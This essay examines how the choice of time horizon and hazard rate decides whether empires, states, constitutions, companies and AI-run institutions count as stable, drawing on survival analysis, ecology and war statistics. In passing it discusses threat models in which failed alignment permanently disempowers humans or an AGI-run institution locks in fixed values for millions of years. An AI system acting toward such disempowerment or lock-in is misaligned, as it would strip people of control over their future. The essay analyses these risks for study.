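# How the choice of time horizon shapes claims about stability in long-term AI risk arguments

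## Time horizons, rates of change and the claims in dispute

Arguments about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence often depend on whether something will last, such as a government, a set of values, human control over machines, or the good that an action does today. A claim that something will or won't last is incomplete without a time horizon, the period over which someone judges the claim or counts an action's consequences. People often leave the horizon out, and some of their disagreements arise only for that reason.

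Three claims about stability seem to conflict. Historians and others often say that empires always fall, and the record supports them. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) put the average duration of 168 empires at 298 years. Sceptics about planning for the distant future say that the effects of our actions "wash out", meaning that the expected difference an action makes fades over time. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats this as one of the most common objections to trying to improve the long-run future, and argues against it. Finally, Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an AI-run institution could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

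"Empires always fall" and "effects fade" both suggest that nothing lasts a million years, but they are less informative about shorter periods. The first is a claim about millennia, so it is of little use to someone deciding whether to sign a ten-year treaty with an empire. The second doesn't specify how fast effects fade. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) denies that anyone can justifiably expect to improve the world a billion years from now, but he still recommends "humble, uncertain conjectures" about the next thousand years. The claim about AI does specify how long an institution could last, but the durations range from millions of years to a trillion, and its authors are not equally confident about all of them. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long by stagnating.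 For a trillion years they say "more likely than not", and only if no alien civilisation interferes. They also claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone would build it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to have the aims and behaviour that people intend. People who work on AI risk care about long-run stability because it can be harmful or valuable. A regime with bad values that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe, a loss from which humanity does not recover. But liberal democracy, or a ban on some terrible weapon, also needs stability to survive. According to Forethought's 2023 paper, failed alignment could result in permanent human disempowerment, and "permanent" is also a claim about a time horizon.

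### Hazard rates and survival curves

Most of the vocabulary comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted until now. The survival curve, S(t), is the chance that the thing still exists at time t.

The simplest case is a constant hazard rate, r. In any short stretch of time dt, the chance of survival shrinks by the fraction r × dt, so S falls at a rate proportional to its own size. The curve with that property is

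S(t) = exp(−rt)

Counting in whole years gives almost the same answer. At a hazard rate of 1/300 per year, the chance of getting through each year is 299/300, so the chance of getting through a hundred years is (299/300)^100, or about 0.72.

The half-life of such a curve, the time at which the chance of survival reaches one half, is 0.693/r. The mean lifetime is 1/r, which is longer because a few cases survive for a very long time. NIST's *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives both formulas and states that no other lifetime distribution has a constant failure rate. With r = 1/300, the half-life is 208 years and the mean lifetime is 300 years, but only 37% of cases reach the mean.

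The 1/300 rate has some empirical basis. Ciliberti's empires lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, which is close to the median that a constant hazard rate predicts for that mean. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper on how long detectable alien civilisations might survive, fits the same type of curve to past human civilisations and gets a mean of 336 years, though it describes its sample as neither representative nor unbiased.

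A process with a constant hazard rate is memoryless, meaning that its age gives no information about its remaining life. If empires had a constant hazard rate, one that had stood for a thousand years would have the same chance of surviving the next decade as a new one. Ord (2025) explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the half-life is then the median remaining lifespan from any starting time. A constant hazard rate is the right baseline to argue from, though people tend to find it hard to believe of institutions and it may not be true of them.

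Characteristic time is a broader term for the time a system typically takes to change state or to lose the effect of a disturbance. When the hazard rate r is constant, the natural measure is the mean lifetime, 1/r.

### One empire, four horizons

Suppose, then, that an empire has a constant hazard rate of 1/300 per year.

| Time horizon | Horizon ÷ characteristic time | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
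| 10 years | 0.03 | 97% |
| 100 years | 0.33 | 72% |
| 1,000 years | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 years | 33 | 3 in 10^15 |

Every row describes the same empire. A merchant with a ten-year contract can reasonably call it stable, while someone planning for the next ten thousand years can reasonably call it doomed, even though they agree on all the facts.

The middle column shows the general idea, which is that a verdict of stability depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the characteristic time. With T for the horizon and τ for the characteristic time, the formula becomes S = exp(−T/τ). An institution with a mean lifetime of 3 million years has a 3.6% chance of lasting 10 million years, the same chance the empire has of lasting 1,000 years.

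The verdict also reverses over a fairly narrow range of horizons. Survival is at least 90% likely when the horizon is below about a tenth of the characteristic time, and at most 10% likely when the horizon exceeds 2.3 times that. For the empire, those limits are 32 years and 691 years. Two people who both demand 90% confidence can therefore reach opposite conclusions about it if one thinks in decades and the other in millennia.

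Physicists call the inverse of this ratio the Deborah number. *The Deborah Number* (1964), an after-dinner speech by Marcus Reiner, defines it as a material's relaxation time (how long it takes to give way under stress) divided by the time of observation. A material behaves as a solid when the number is large and as a liquid when it is small. The name comes from the biblical prophetess Deborah, who sang that the mountains flowed before the Lord. Reiner said that mountains do flow, but nobody lives long enough to see it. He suggested that engineers replace the time of observation with the time of service, for example by comparing the relaxation time of concrete with how long a bridge has to stand. Anyone designing a constitution could likewise compare how long it has to last with how long it would take to give way under pressure.

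A horizon can also be too short. *Ordering in statistical systems on the way to the thermodynamic limit* (2025) gives two conditions for treating a physical system as in equilibrium. The observation must last much longer than the system's local fluctuations, but not longer than the lifetime of the system's current state. Likewise, a government's survival through one quiet week is weak evidence that it is stable.

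Stating both horizons in years does not settle everything, but it makes the substantive disagreement much easier to see. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution with a constant hazard rate would need a rate of about 1 in 9.5 million per year, some 32,000 times lower than the empire's. The claims about empires and AI are therefore compatible only if AGI could cut the hazard rate by roughly that factor. Forethought's 2023 paper argues that it could, because machines need not age, die or rebel.

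### When the hazard rate changes

A constant rate is a simplification. An account on the website Resilience describes two large datasets of states in which the risk of ending rose over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. A changing rate is still easy to handle, because the chance of survival is exp(−total), where the total is the sum of the yearly hazard rates. NIST recommends a version of this method that approximates any changing rate by a series of short periods, each with a constant rate.

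When the hazard rate changes over time, a single characteristic time no longer summarises the risk. A civilisation that faces a hazard rate of 1/100 per year for fifty years and 1/10,000 per year afterwards has a 61% chance of surviving the fifty years and a 55% chance of surviving a thousand. Making the horizon twenty times longer changes the result little, because most of the risk comes early. Schwitzgebel attributes similar reasoning to longtermists, who hold that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. They argue that the risk will drop to almost nothing once we get through a uniquely dangerous period.

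Evidence for a falling hazard rate needs careful interpretation, though, because the average rate across a group of regimes can fall even when each regime's rate is constant. Suppose half of all new regimes are fragile, with a hazard rate of 1 in 50 per year, and half are sturdy, with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The average rate is about 1 in 95 at the start. After two centuries most of the fragile regimes have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1 in 700. An observer might wrongly conclude that individual regimes grow more secure with age.

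The same problem arises in tests of AI agents, where "time horizon" has a different meaning. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) rate an agent by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant hazard rate throughout a task, which implies that the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50%. Kwa and colleagues had found it four to six times shorter. Later fits pointed to a hazard rate that declines within a task, and Ord changed his mind. But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that these success curves cannot establish that the hazard rate declines within a task, because tasks of unequal difficulty, each with a constant rate, can produce the same curve. Even a rate that rises within each task can fit. Running the same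 task repeatedly helps to separate these possibilities, but researchers cannot do the same with the history of a civilization such as the Roman Empire.

### What lasts, what makes a difference, and what anyone can foresee

Even when a horizon and a hazard rate are specified, "will it last?" can be a question about whether a state of the world will last, whether the difference made by an action will last, or whether we can predict either.

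A state can last while the difference made by bringing it about disappears. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), calls a state persistent when the chance per unit of time of leaving it is low. He points out that an action makes a lasting difference only if the alternative is persistent too. Suppose a parliament passes a reform whose hazard rate of repeal is 1/300 per year, and that whenever the reform is not in force, some parliament adopts it at a rate of 1/50 per year. The reform has a 72% chance of standing unrepealed for a century. But the difference made by passing it now shrinks at the sum of the two rates, with a characteristic time of only 43 years. After a century, the chance that the reform is in force is 87% if the vote succeeded and 77% if it failed, so the vote changes that chance by only about 10 percentage points.

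The reverse can happen too. Forethought's 2025 essay describes scenarios in which either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent AI. In both cases, the system of government might later change so dramatically that no particular regime lasts, yet which country came out ahead could still affect how well the future goes.

A lasting effect may still be unpredictable. Schwitzgebel argues that raising your hand now will disturb particles whose effects ripple outwards for as long as the universe exists. Nobody can say whether those effects will do good or harm, so they cannot guide action. Tarsney distinguishes two kinds of pessimism about improving the far future. The first holds that nothing we can do would substantially improve it, even if we knew the objective chances of every outcome. The second holds that such actions exist but we cannot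 identify them. He finds the second far more plausible, because a person who knew all the chances could write a book of instructions for the world's key people and institutions, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it.

The evidence on ordinary forecasting covers much shorter horizons than arguments about long-term AI risk do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined towards chance about five years out, though Tarsney notes that they stayed significantly better than chance. Tarsney defines the far future as beginning a thousand years from now, and he knows of no dataset of forecasts that look even a century ahead.

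## What counts as persisting, and how long one must watch

Estimating a hazard rate requires counting endings, so one has to decide what to track, precisely enough to recognise its end, and how long to watch. People often make both decisions without noticing. Persistence means the continued existence of a specified feature of the world, under a stated rule for what counts as the same feature. Without that rule, two historians can agree about every event in a country's past and still disagree about whether its state survived.

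### One state or many

China had emperors from 221 BCE to 1912, a span of 2,132 years. Someone who tracks the imperial state can count a single ending in that time. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) mentions an analysis that instead tracks the 22 ruling dynasties of the same years, or one ending every 97 years on average. A court official had good reason to care about the dynasty, while a merchant who needed only an emperor, a currency and a tax collector could care about the state. Counting the empire as one state also requires a rule about gaps, since rival states divided China for most of the period from 220 to 589.

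The Roman Empire began in 27 BCE, when Octavian became Augustus. It lasted 502 years if it ended with the last western emperor in 476, and 1,479 years if it ended when the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453. The people of the eastern empire called themselves Romans throughout, and later scholars named them "Byzantine". Here too the longer count depends on a rule about gaps, because crusaders and their successors held Constantinople from 1204 to 1261.

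Kemp's data on state lifetimes count both Rome's change from republic to empire and a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another as the end of a state. The dates follow historians' usual chronologies, which have no common definition of a state's end. Kemp would prefer a stricter definition, such as a prolonged loss of sovereignty.

A constitution's text can survive while its meaning changes. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of "equal protection of the laws" allowed racial segregation. In 1954, with the text unchanged, it held that the same words forbade segregation in public schools. A rule that keeps humans in control of AI could decay in a similar way. The law might still require an official to approve every decision long after officials had stopped reading what they approved.

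Values can also outlive the regime that imposed them. Emperor Theodosius made Nicene Christianity the official religion of the Roman Empire in 380, and it has survived to this day even though the western empire fell within a century. So even if regimes always fall, that is only limited comfort to someone who fears an AI-run regime with bad values, because the next regime might share those values.

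### The grain of a claim

Ecologists describe these choices with the terms grain and extent. Wiens (1989), in *Spatial scaling in ecology*, defines the grain of a study as the size of its individual units of observation and the extent as the whole area it covers, and compares them to the mesh and overall size of a sieve. Researchers cannot detect patterns finer than the grain, or generalise beyond the extent without assuming that things work the same way there. Wiens wrote mainly about space but thought that similar arguments apply to time. For an institution, the grain is the smallest change that we would say makes it a different institution.

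Something defined by a broad category lasts longer than something defined by a narrower category within it. A dynasty can fall while the state survives, but it can't keep ruling a state that has broken up, so the state's hazard rate can't be higher than the dynasty's. Suppose a dynasty has a 1% chance of falling each year, and one in ten of these falls breaks up the state. A given dynasty then has a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years, while the state has a 61% chance.

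Clauset (2019) recounts in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson showed that the measured length of the British coastline grows as the ruler gets shorter. The number of "collapses" in a country's history likewise grows as the historian's categories get finer.

Claims made at a coarse grain are less informative. Some government will very likely rule in China in 500 years, but hardly anyone needs to know that. People go wrong when they gather evidence at a coarse grain and draw a conclusion at a fine one. For example, the Catholic Church has lasted for many centuries, but that doesn't show that an organisation can keep its values fixed for that long. Showing that would require tracking the Church's doctrines and how people applied them.

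The ecologist Frank Rahel argued in 1990, in *The Hierarchical Nature of Community Persistence*, that this confusion explained much of the controversy over whether communities of species persist. In a lake, for example, the number of fish of each species may swing widely from year to year while the ranking from most common to rarest barely changes, and the list of species present may be steadier still. One ecologist could call the community unstable and another could call it persistent using the same data. Rahel concluded that a claim about persistence holds only for a particular scale of analysis, and that ecologists should state that scale when they make the claim.

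The same data can show more or less stability depending on the measure. *Inter-personal diversity and temporal dynamics of dental, tongue, and salivary microbiota* reports tests for gradual change in the bacteria of healthy mouths, across 30 combinations of person and site. It found significant drift over time in 30% of the combinations with a measure that weights each species by its abundance, and in 63% with one that only registers which species are present. The fish example would suggest the opposite. But the second measure isn't simply a coarser version of the first. It gives a rare species as much weight as a common one, and rare species come and go, which probably explains the higher figure.

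### One full turnover

Ecology's best-known answer to how long one must watch comes from Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa's 1983 paper, *On the Evidence Needed to Judge Ecological Stability or Persistence*. They said ecologists must follow a population or community through at least one complete turnover before calling it stable, so that every individual present at the start has died and others have had the chance to replace it. If the original individuals are still alive, the community may be unchanged only because they live a long time. For example, twenty years without change in an oak wood don't show whether young oaks will replace the old ones.

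According to *The legacy of Connell's long-term time-series data*, Connell's long observations of desert shrubs in the Mojave revealed "a striking absence of change", along with extremely low rates of recruitment, growth and mortality. By his criterion, that is not yet evidence of a stable community, because so few of the shrubs have needed replacing.

The test works fairly well for politics. A dictatorship still run by its founder may have lasted only because the founder is healthy and competent, so we will learn much more about its stability from its first succession. The test works less well for an institution run by AI systems that never die or retire. Such an institution might last without ever replacing its members, so the relevant test would be whether it can survive hardware failures, copying errors and changes in its surroundings.

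Few ecological studies are long enough to pass. *Measuring change in biological communities* cites a review of 548 studies of change over time, three quarters of which averaged fewer than 16 samples over time. The required length also varies greatly with the organism. *Intrinsic ecological dynamics drive biodiversity turnover in model metacommunities* describes simulations in which communities shifted from one mix of species to another without outside disturbance. These shifts took roughly 10 to 50 times as long as a single population needs to grow to its limit, which means years for stream invertebrates and centuries or more for trees.

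Watching for too short a time can even reverse the result. Luo, Hallett and colleagues (2025), in *Short time series obscure compensatory dynamics in ecological communities*, studied whether plant species rise and fall together or offset one another, which keeps the whole community steadier. In their models, competition made species rise and fall together over short periods but offset one another over long ones. More than 2,000 real time series fitted this prediction. Communities with more species looked more synchronised in short series and less synchronised in long ones.

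### Measuring how fast a community changes

One full turnover is a minimum, and it is hard to apply to a community whose species have very different lifespans. *The characteristic time of ecological communities* (Ontiveros, Capitán and colleagues, 2021) estimated a characteristic time for each community using only records of which species were present and when. It used 11 data sets, including bacteria on human skin, insects and spiders on mangrove islands, reef fish, birds and sagebrush plants, with records that ran from half a year to 50 years.

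Their model comes from the theory of island biogeography. Let S be the number of species at a site and P the number in the surrounding region. Absent species arrive at a rate c and present ones disappear at a rate e, so

dS/dt = c(P − S) − eS

Any gap between S and its long-run average then shrinks at the rate c + e, and the characteristic time is 1/(c + e). The fading effect of the parliamentary reform in the previous section followed the same formula. For the mangrove islands, the estimated rates were 0.0056 and 0.0114 per day, which give a characteristic time of about 59 days. For birds on the Farne Islands off England, it is about four and a half years. Bacteria on people's hands changed within days, while those in soil took more than seven months.

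Ontiveros and colleagues then divided the characteristic time by the interval between samples, to see how densely ecologists had sampled each community relative to how fast it changed. Two data sets covered enough sites for a comparison, one of mangrove arthropods and one of bacteria in Spanish salt lakes. In both, communities sampled more densely by this measure tended to have more similar consecutive samples, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.98. Similarity was the share of all species found in either sample that appeared in both.

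Less can change in a shorter interval, but this is easy to forget. Wiens compared short-term forecasts for large, slow systems to using one snapshot of a forest to predict another taken moments later. The prediction would be excellent, but we would learn nothing from it about how forests work. Someone who checks every year on a government with a characteristic time of 300 years will find it still there 99.7% of the time, and a long run of such checks can feel like strong evidence of stability.

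Ontiveros and colleagues conjecture that a community needs four to five characteristic times to settle after a huge disturbance, by which point less than 2% of the initial gap remains. Their model assumes that species don't interact and all share the same rates. The second assumption failed on the Farne Islands, where four bird species were always present while the others came and went. The model overestimated turnover there until the researchers excluded those four.

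### The long peace

Both choices matter in the dispute about the "long peace", the relative absence of large wars between states since 1945. Some scholars credit nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy or international institutions, while others suspect that the world has been lucky.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset published the best-known test of the luck hypothesis in 2018 and described it again in his 2019 chapter. He used the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. In his model, which Richardson had proposed decades earlier, wars start at a constant rate, regardless of when earlier wars began, and their sizes follow a power law. With Clauset's estimate of the exponent, a tenfold higher death threshold leaves about 30% as many wars. A few very large wars then account for most of the deaths, and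 long quiet stretches occur by chance. The model is stationary, meaning that neither the rate nor the distribution of sizes changes over time.

Clauset defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of wars in his record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could produce such a lull, he simulated many histories, keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size picked at random from the whole record. In 62% of these histories, some stretch of 64 years was at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

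He also estimated that the pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years after 2003 before chance became an implausible explanation. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. In a rough calculation using the average rate for the whole record, the expected number of large wars in the 64 years from 1940 is about 8.5, and the chance of five or fewer is 15%. After another century at the post-war pace, the total would be about 13 instead of the expected 22, and the chance of a total that low would be about 3%.

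Clauset allows that something may have changed, but says the change can't have been dramatic, because a dramatic one would already be visible. In an interview with Nautilus, he put the wait to detect a change at 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information about who fights whom, where and why might shorten it. He also pointed out that stability over 200 years doesn't extend indefinitely into the past. Under his model, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years. Human history is far longer than that and contains no such war, so the rules of conflict must have changed at some point. In a 2018 University of Colorado Boulder article, he said that human decisions shape wars in the shorter term, while the international system moderates the influence of those decisions on longer and larger patterns.

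The main reply disputes which wars belong in the count. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object that for the 19th century and the early 20th, the Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states. It therefore omits the American Civil War and many colonial wars, which makes the 19th century look too peaceful. They used another database, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and doesn't require the combatants to be states. Up to 1950, about 1.34 such wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not fallen, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000.

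The evidence is weaker for larger wars. After 1950 there were 28 wars that killed more than the median of 4,178 combatants, compared with about 40 expected at the earlier rate. If the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing so few would be a little over 3%. Well above the median, there are too few wars to tell. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even at the median, their test would have less than an even chance of detecting a 30% slowdown. A failure to find a decline in the biggest wars is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

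Other statisticians have found a change without switching databases. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) models the whole distribution of battle deaths in the 95 interstate wars, not just its extreme end, and identifies 1950 as the most likely turning point. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the break might instead have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between before and after was clear. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) searches for breaks without deciding in advance where they might be. It finds some around 1910 and 1950, at either end of the world wars, and possible others in the 1830s and 1990s. The unusual period may therefore be the violent one from about 1910 to 1950, rather than the peace that followed.

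Researchers also disagree about whether to measure wars by raw deaths or by deaths as a share of world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (van Weezel, 2020) found no evidence of decline in the raw sizes of wars. Dividing deaths by world population makes a decline much easier to find, and Spagat and colleagues defend the practice because it approximates one person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this division nearly always produces an apparent decline, even if wars haven't changed. Dividing by population is appropriate for asking whether life has become safer, but not for asking whether states have become less likely to start a war that kills ten million people.

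The case that there have been fewer conventional wars since 1950 is strong. But the record is too short to settle whether the same is true of the very largest wars, which matter most to arguments about catastrophe.

### Zero events in 80 years

A period without events can rule out only the higher hazard rates. At a constant hazard rate r, the chance of n years without an event is exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n years without an event, any rate up to about 3/n per year is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Doctors use the same rule for complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

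About 80 years have passed since the last war between great powers. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/80, or 3.75% per year, on the rate of such wars, which is about one every 27 years. The table compares that limit with two lower rates.

| Yearly rate of great-power war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of one in the next 10 years | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
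| 3 in 80 | 5% | 31% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 1% | 10% |

The 80 years without a great-power war fit the lower rates better but don't rule out any of the three. At every rate in the table, such a war is less likely than not over the next decade. Over the next century, the chance ranges from 10% to near certainty, depending on the rate.

Even the figure of 80 depends on how one defines a great power. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so if China was already a great power, the count starts in 1953 and the limit rises to about 4.1%. Europe's great powers had long spells of peace before, including one from 1871 to 1914. An observer at the end of those 43 years could have ruled out only rates above 7% per year.

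*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper 95% bound like this one, chosen out of caution, can backfire when people use it as an estimate in further calculations. The paper recommends using all the available information, which here would include the frequency of great-power wars before 1945 and the effects of nuclear weapons. The rule also assumes a constant rate, so the limit is unreliable if the danger is growing.

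The same rule can be used in reverse to find how many years without an event would support a claim of safety. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 per year takes about 3,000 years without an event. Confirming by observation alone that an institution has a 90% chance of lasting a million years would take about 28 million years. Watching many institutions at once shortens the wait, since 100 of them provide 3,000 institution-years of data in 30 years, but only if they fail independently and at similar rates.

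## How long states, empires and institutions have lasted

Researchers have pooled the lifetimes of hundreds of empires that have already ended to see how the risk of ending changed with age. They agree that a typical empire or state lasted a few centuries, but disagree about whether getting older made it less likely to end, more likely or neither.

### Empires, states and emperors

The best-known early test is Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), which covers 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Arbesman found a mean lifetime of about 220 years and a good fit to an exponential curve, which implies that an empire's risk of ending did not change with its age. More complicated equations fit the data more closely, as Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* notes, but the exponential needs only one parameter.

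In the data Discover reprints, 14 of the 41 empires (34%) lasted less than a century. Of the remaining 27, nine (33%) ended in their second century, and eight of the 18 left after that (44%) ended in their third. With a constant hazard rate and Arbesman's mean, about 37% of the surviving empires would end in each century. With so few empires, the data fit a constant rate, but they would also fit a slowly rising one.

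Ciliberti used four times as many empires and found the mean lifetime of 298 years and median of 210 cited earlier. The standard deviation is 310 years, close to the mean, as expected for an exponential distribution. A common test of fit gave a p-value of 0.71, which is no reason to reject the exponential. Ciliberti points out that this doesn't prove the distribution is exponential. The test was also less likely to reject it because he estimated the distribution's mean from the same data.

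The longest lifetimes are a harder test of the curve. If the mean lifetime is 298 years, about 6 of 168 empires should last more than a thousand years, and Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires all did. But two of them, the Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in Iran, lasted around 2,000 years, and the expected number lasting that long is 0.2. The curve fits the data well up to a thousand years but may fail by two thousand.

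Ciliberti suggests that age brings no advantage because an empire's rivals keep adapting too. Even with a constant hazard rate, an empire's end may be predictable from something other than its age. Ciliberti estimated each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted longer than average shrank noticeably over the last fifth of their lives, while shorter-lived ones mostly ended without any visible decline.

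Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with more cases. They used 324 states from MOROS, Kemp's dataset of state lifetimes, and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both, the hazard rate rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's founding and then levelled off. This levelling off is why a few states can last for millennia, whereas nobody lives to 150 because an adult human's risk of dying keeps doubling roughly every eight years.

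In this finding, 200 years is the age at which the risk stops rising, but people often report it as the average lifespan. Resource, the magazine of Wageningen University, titled a 2023 article *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, and Resilience titled a 2024 article *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years.

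Kemp, a co-author of the Scheffer study, wrote in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the rise in the hazard rate remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. The team suspects that states lose resilience as inequality, environmental damage and conflict among elites build up. Systems that are losing resilience usually recover more slowly from shocks, and Kemp cites signs of this in the populations of the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, after droughts and other shocks just before they collapsed. Those are only two cases, and Scheffer told Resource that such data don't exist for most premodern states, so the rise is better supported than any explanation of it.

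Smaller studies also disagree. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, found that between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE the risk of a civilisation ending rose with its age, as the risk of death does for humans. The analysis of 22 Chinese dynasties that Kemp cites found that their lifespans followed a power law, which means the hazard rate fell with age.

Rulers' reigns are shorter than the lifetimes of states and empires, and their endings are clearer. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* describes a study with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg of how long Chinese emperors reigned between 221 BCE and 1911 CE. The reigns were memoryless, meaning that the chance of one ending didn't depend on how long it had already lasted, and their half-life was 10 years. The length of a reign didn't even depend on the emperor's age when it began.

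Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood (2007), in *Brittle power*, found that the lengths of Roman emperors' reigns followed an exponential pattern. They take this to mean that reigns ended unexpectedly, without a build-up of political or economic tension. The data support only the weaker claim that the time an emperor had already ruled didn't help to predict when he would fall. Tensions could still have built up under many emperors, quickly under some and slowly under others.

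### Why the studies disagree

Arbesman and Scheffer may disagree partly because they count an empire's life from different points. Arbesman's data come from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of empires on historical maps. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, Taagepera (1978) counted an empire's life from when it first reached 80% of its stable maximum size to when it later fell to 50%. By that definition, Egypt's New Kingdom lasted from about 1500 to 1000 BCE. Rome lasted only four centuries in the table that Discover reprints.

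This definition leaves out most of an empire's early years. If young states are less likely to end than old ones, as Scheffer and colleagues found, Arbesman's data would largely fail to show it. Ciliberti's data might also fail to show it, because his average empire was already about two thirds of its maximum size when its record began. A state's hazard rate could rise for two centuries after its founding and still look constant in data that start only once it has become a large empire.

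Taagepera's rule for interruptions also makes old empires look somewhat more durable in the data. He treated a revived empire as a new one only if the breakdown had lasted more than 30% of the empire's previous duration. Egypt's Old and Middle Kingdoms count separately because about 270 years of breakdown followed some 500 years of rule. An empire that had stood for a thousand years could have had the same 270-year breakdown and still counted as one empire. Taagepera had a sensible reason for the rule, since a five-year collapse matters more to a state that has existed for only one generation.

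The longest lifetimes are also the least certain. Elam lasted 1,000 years according to Taagepera and about 2,000 according to Ciliberti, while Kemp left it out of MOROS. Taagepera warned that Elam may look durable only because historians know so little about the periods when it broke down. Removing it from Arbesman's 41 empires lowers their mean lifetime from about 215 years to 196. The Venetian Empire is also among the 30 polities that Kemp excluded because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. Elam and the Venetian Empire are both among Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires.

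MOROS probably also leaves out some very short-lived polities. To count as a state, a polity needed institutions that could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. That definition is reasonable, but it excludes polities that fell apart when their founder died. States that lasted only a few years also leave fewer records. Both problems make young states look safer than they were, which could exaggerate the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found over the first two centuries.

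Lifespans also vary with the kind of polity. Kemp's book gives an average of 155 years for empires of more than a million square kilometres, less than half his average for states in general. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, found that large polities spent a median of 130 years above half their peak size, and that those that expanded faster tended to contract sooner. An average for all states is therefore a poor guide to how long a large, fast-growing empire will last.

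The studies also combine very different endings. Besides the coups mentioned earlier, the "terminations" in MOROS include the loss of government, writing and much of the population. Kemp writes that most states did not end in societal collapse, and he wants future versions of the data to separate collapses from changes of elite. Until then, these studies can't show whether collapse became more likely as states aged or whether only coups did. The answer could differ greatly depending on which endings are counted, as with the choice between counting dynasties and counting the Chinese state.

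The archaeologist Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. If he is right, two states that face droughts equally often can have very different hazard rates.

The agreement between MOROS and Seshat is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kemp built MOROS partly from Seshat's entries. He also drew on Taagepera's surveys, the source of Arbesman's data. It seems fairly safe to say that large states typically lasted one to three centuries, and that their risk of ending did not fall much with age and may have risen in their early years.

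### Constitutions, companies, universities and churches

Modern institutions are better documented. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that about half of the national constitutions written since 1789 last 19 years or less, and roughly one in five reaches the age of 50. A constant hazard rate with the same median would leave 16% in force after 50 years, slightly fewer than they found.

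The surplus could come from grouping together countries whose constitutions tend to last for different lengths of time, as with the fragile and sturdy regimes earlier. Ginsburg and colleagues estimate that a typical constitution lasts 32 years in Western Europe and 12 in Latin America.

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. Their hazard rate was roughly constant, with a half-life of about a decade, and differed little between business sectors. Here too, institutions often end without collapsing. A company bought by a competitor disappears from the stock exchange, but its factories, staff and products may carry on.

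Shawna Anderson and colleagues, in *Dearly Departed* (2008), estimated that about 1% of American congregations close each year, one of the lowest rates found for any type of organisation. If that rate stayed constant, half of congregations would survive for at least 69 years. But the estimate rests on less than a decade of observation, so it is much better evidence about the next ten years than about the next hundred.

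The table compares these cases. The last column assumes that the hazard rate stays constant.

| Institution | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reign of a Chinese emperor | 10 years | 0.1% |
| Listed North American company | about 10 years | 0.1% |
| National constitution | 19 years | 3% |
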